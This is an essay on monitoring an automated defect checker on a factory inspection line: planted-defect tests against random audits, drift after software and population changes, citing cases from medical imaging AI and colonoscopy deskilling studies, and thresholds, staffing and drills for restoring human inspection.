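Change control works only for changes that somebody reports. If a plastics supplier alters its recipe without telling anyone, the factory depends on the last two clauses, which cover monitoring inputs and measuring performance. Monitoring inputs takes little work because nobody has to determine which casings are defective. But brightness can drift harmlessly, and a new kind of crack can appear in photographs whose metrics are all normal. The draft doesn't specify how often to measure performance or how large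 a sample to use, so a factory can easily choose a sample that is far too small.

### Why small random audits mislead

Suppose the first inspector and the machine together pass nearly 50,000 items a month, about 25 of them defective. An auditor picks 300 of the passed items at random and re-examines them carefully. She can expect to find 300 × 25 / 50,000 = 0.15 defective items, and will find none about 86% of the time.

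If escapes double to 50, she will still find none about 74% of the time. Even if the inspector and the machine both missed all 250 defects, she would find none in more than one month out of five. A year of clean audits would therefore give the factory very little evidence about whether escapes had doubled.

Planting 100 known defects each month gives a much clearer answer. When 25 of 250 defects escape, the joint miss rate is 10%, so about 10 planted defects should get past both checks. If the rate doubles, about 20 will. If the factory investigates whenever 16 or more get through, it will do so without cause in about 4% of months and will notice a doubling in the first month about 87% of the time. A rise from 10% to 15% is harder to detect, with a 43% chance in any one month and about 82% over three.

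To do as well with random audits, the auditor would have to re-examine about 20,000 items a month and miss nothing herself.

The factory has to make new test items whenever the product changes. If it keeps planting scratched black casings after the line has switched to white ones, the test results will stay good even if the checker misses scratches on the white ones.

Audits are still useful for finding kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant, particularly if the auditor focuses on passed items with high defect scores. If 15 of the 25 escapes are among the 1,000 passed items with the highest scores, a sample of 300 from that group will contain about four or five. Sampling this way doesn't measure the overall miss rate, and it can't find defects in items that the machine confidently scores as sound.

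The problem is greatest where no person sees the items the machine clears. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals would then lose their usual audits, which depend on discrepancies in radiologists' reports. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. This works less well when errors are rare. A sample of 300 will contain about three abnormal X-rays if the AI's error rate among them is 1%, but probably none if it is one in 2,000.

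### Two cheaper measurements

The factory can also run a fixed set of stored photographs through the model every morning. With the kind of model that draft Annex 22 allows, even one score that differs from the day before means somebody has changed the model or its settings. Running a fixed set of real casings past the camera tests the lens and lighting too. If the stored photographs give the usual scores and the casings don't, the fault is probably in the equipment, or the casings have picked up new marks from handling.

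The other measurement comes from the first inspector, as long as he doesn't see the machine's results. In a month when the machine misses 50 defects, he catches 25 of them and the other 25 escape. The senior inspector who settles disagreements confirms the 25 he caught, so the factory gets a monthly count of some of the machine's misses without planting defects.

This count is much more useful than the total number of disagreements. Suppose the machine's miss rate doubles to 40%, and its misses double both among the defects he catches and among those he misses. The number of defects only he catches rises from 25 to 50, but the number only the machine catches falls from 50 to 25, so the number of defects they disagree on stays at 75. They also disagree on about 1,950 sound items a month, and that number doesn't change either.

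A rise in total disagreements is mainly a sign of more false alarms. If the machine's false alarm rate rose from 2% to 3%, there would be almost 480 more disagreements a month, which would be easy to notice.

### Losses of accuracy after a change

Deployed systems don't always get worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research that tested 128 combinations of models and data from several fields and found that performance declined over time in 91% of them, but notes that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will decline. The documented cases are more useful for showing what goes wrong and who notices.

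After a software upgrade to the mammography machines at a Scottish screening service, the share of women an AI system would have recalled each month rose from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The AI had not changed, and the radiologists who read the same images first were about as accurate as before. Researchers ran the AI on stored images, so its results did not affect any woman's care.

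The researchers found the cause by plotting the recall rate for each machine separately. The jumps came on different dates, and information stored with the images showed that the machines had been upgraded on those dates. The supplier then set a separate threshold for each software version. If the upgrade had lowered the AI's scores instead, the AI would have missed more cancers and recalled fewer women, and a programme watching only for extra work would probably have seen this as an improvement. *The impact of updated imaging software* found that some models for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound worked well with new software and others worked poorly.

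A change in population can be harder to interpret. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that estimates each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the patients the score placed in the riskiest tenth. The share who were then admitted or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false alarms. The study was retrospective and was published years later.

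Most of this fall can be explained by admissions and deaths becoming rarer, from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, rather than by the score becoming worse at telling patients apart. With an unchanged sensitivity and false alarm rate, that alone would have lowered the share to about 15%. The score still detected about 48% of the cases. Kolla and colleagues also found no significant drift before the pandemic. On the inspection line, a better moulding process would likewise increase the share of the machine's rejections that are false, even if the machine worked as before. The factory should therefore track the miss rate and false alarm rate separately, and not rely on the share of rejections that turn out to be right.

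Sometimes a system stops receiving anything to check. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 AI programs that process medical images. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, the scanner's label for a series of images had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised them. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had cut the program off. Staff noticed through a weekly email of run counts and control charts, which show whether a number has moved outside its usual range.

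These programs mostly outline organs or improve images, so a doctor who needed the result would eventually have noticed it was missing. A checker that reports only defects is more dangerous when it stops working, because a lack of reports looks the same as a lack of defects. The factory should compare the number of items the checker examined with the number the factory produced.

Before accepting a supplier's new model, an organisation can run the old and new versions on the same past cases. Researchers did this with two versions of Transpara, the system in the MASAI trial, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations, including 737 cancers found at screening and 200 interval cancers (AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*). *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a similar comparison on test sets that British screening uses to assess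 its human readers. A factory could do the same with stored photographs, if it has kept enough with reliable labels.

Many organisations don't yet monitor automated checkers systematically. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring of AI in radiology often depends on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, so hospitals may notice problems late.

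### Whether people keep the skill to take over

A human inspector can take the second check back from AI only if she still has the skill to do it. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to spot polyps. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how well the doctors did without it.

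In the three months before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

Differences between the patients might explain the result. Those in the second period were somewhat younger and more often male, and although the researchers adjusted for both, other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to examination without AI. The paper also doesn't report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much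 they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a comparison of two three-month periods can't rule out seasonal effects or a general trend.

Another figure from the study makes the result harder to interpret. When the same centres used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI (Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025)). The AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

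Later studies found no such decline. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who already found many adenomas improved even when working without AI, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered a single centre, and some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. This is possible, but the study didn't randomise patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

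Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
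| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were about as good after the AI as before. The experienced doctors' small decline could easily be chance, but the confidence interval also allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill may return some time after doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to a factory whose checking machine fails, because the inspectors have to take over at once.

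Deskilling is therefore unproven but worth guarding against. These doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout. A second inspector moved to the packing department no longer inspects anything, so her skill could well decline more than theirs.

### When to bring the second inspector back

The factory should decide before launch which results will make it restore the human check. Otherwise somebody will have to argue for an expensive step during a busy week, using numbers that others can explain away. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning, which leads to an investigation, and a stop, which suspends the system when safety is at risk.

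The table gives possible thresholds for the inspection line, assuming that 25 defects normally escape each month.

| What the factory measures | Usual result | Investigate | Restore the second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects that get past both checks, out of 100 a month | 10 | 16 or more | 20 or more, or 16 or more two months in a row |
| Confirmed defects that only the first inspector caught, a month | 25 | 36 or more | 41 or more |
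| Disagreements between the first inspector and the machine, a month | About 2,025 | Above the range of the past year | More than the senior inspector has time to settle |
| Scores for the stored photographs | Identical | A change with a known, approved cause | Any change that nobody approved |
| Items the machine examined | All items produced | A gap with a known cause | Any unexplained gap |
| Type of casing | Covered by the test | A new supplier or material | For the untested type only |

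If the miss rate hasn't changed, 20 or more of the planted defects would get through in only about one month in 500, so the factory will rarely restore the human check unnecessarily. The factory should also restore the human check after an unapproved model change, even if the new version seems to work well, because it has no test results for that version. Cracks need a separate, stricter limit in the audit, as in the acceptance test.

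If a supplier's update caused the problem, the factory can sometimes fix it more quickly by reinstalling the old version, provided it kept a copy and nothing else has changed since. Retraining the model is rarely a good first response. If the cause is a dirty lens, for example, retraining would teach the model to work with bad photographs.

The factory also has to deal with the items the machine has already passed. If it tests only at the end of each month, a failed test can put up to 50,000 items in doubt. Daily checks with the fixed casings would reduce this to about 1,700 for a fault those casings reveal. The factory should hold the doubtful items still in its warehouse and have people inspect them, starting with the types that could injure a customer.

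### How many people to keep and how to practise

The number of trained people needed depends on the workload. Suppose an inspector needs 20 seconds per casing and can concentrate on inspection for five hours a day, 20 days a month. Examining 50,000 casings once takes about 278 hours, which requires three people. The factory already has three people sharing the first inspector's job, so it needs six once the second check is restored.

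Some of them will be ill or on holiday. If each is available four days out of five, independently of the others, a group of nine can supply six people on about 91% of days and a group of ten on about 97%. In August, when half of them want time off, ten may still be too few.

Ten trained inspectors is about as many as the factory needed before it bought the machine, so the machine saves 278 hours of inspection a month but hardly reduces the number of people who must know how to inspect. If the factory can run at half speed during a failure, it needs only three inspectors on duty, and five trained people would be enough to provide them on about 94% of days. If it chooses half speed, it should do so openly, because a manager under pressure to deliver may otherwise keep the line at full speed with one tired inspector doing the second check.

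The ten people should take turns as first inspector instead of leaving seven in reserve. Each would then inspect for about 28 hours a month and stay in practice. Because the first inspector works without seeing the machine's verdicts, the planted defects also measure how well these people inspect unaided. Where people normally see the machine's output as they inspect, the organisation needs regular days with the machine off, as the Polish centres had. It can then compare the results with its measurements from before launch.

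Work without the machine may also take longer than people remember. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists normally corrected an AI program's outline of the arteries in the head and neck. When the program failed, they had to draw the outline from scratch, and Cook and colleagues report that the median turnaround time rose from 19 to 44 minutes. A department that based its fallback staffing on the 19-minute figure would have less than half the people it needed.

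Every few months, the factory should practise switching to the reserve inspectors without warning, preferably once on a night shift. Somebody declares the machine out of order, and the inspectors take over while the machine keeps recording its results where they can't see them. The quality manager records how long it takes before a person is examining every casing again. A line that runs day and night makes about 70 casings an hour, so a four-hour delay leaves about 280 casings that only one person has checked, and the factory should hold them.

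A drill like this can reveal small problems that nobody would think to put in a plan, such as a missing lamp in the second inspection booth or an expired password for the reject log. The drill should also cover switching back to the automated checker, which first has to repeat its acceptance test and trial run. The second inspectors stay at their stations until the quality manager has seen both results.
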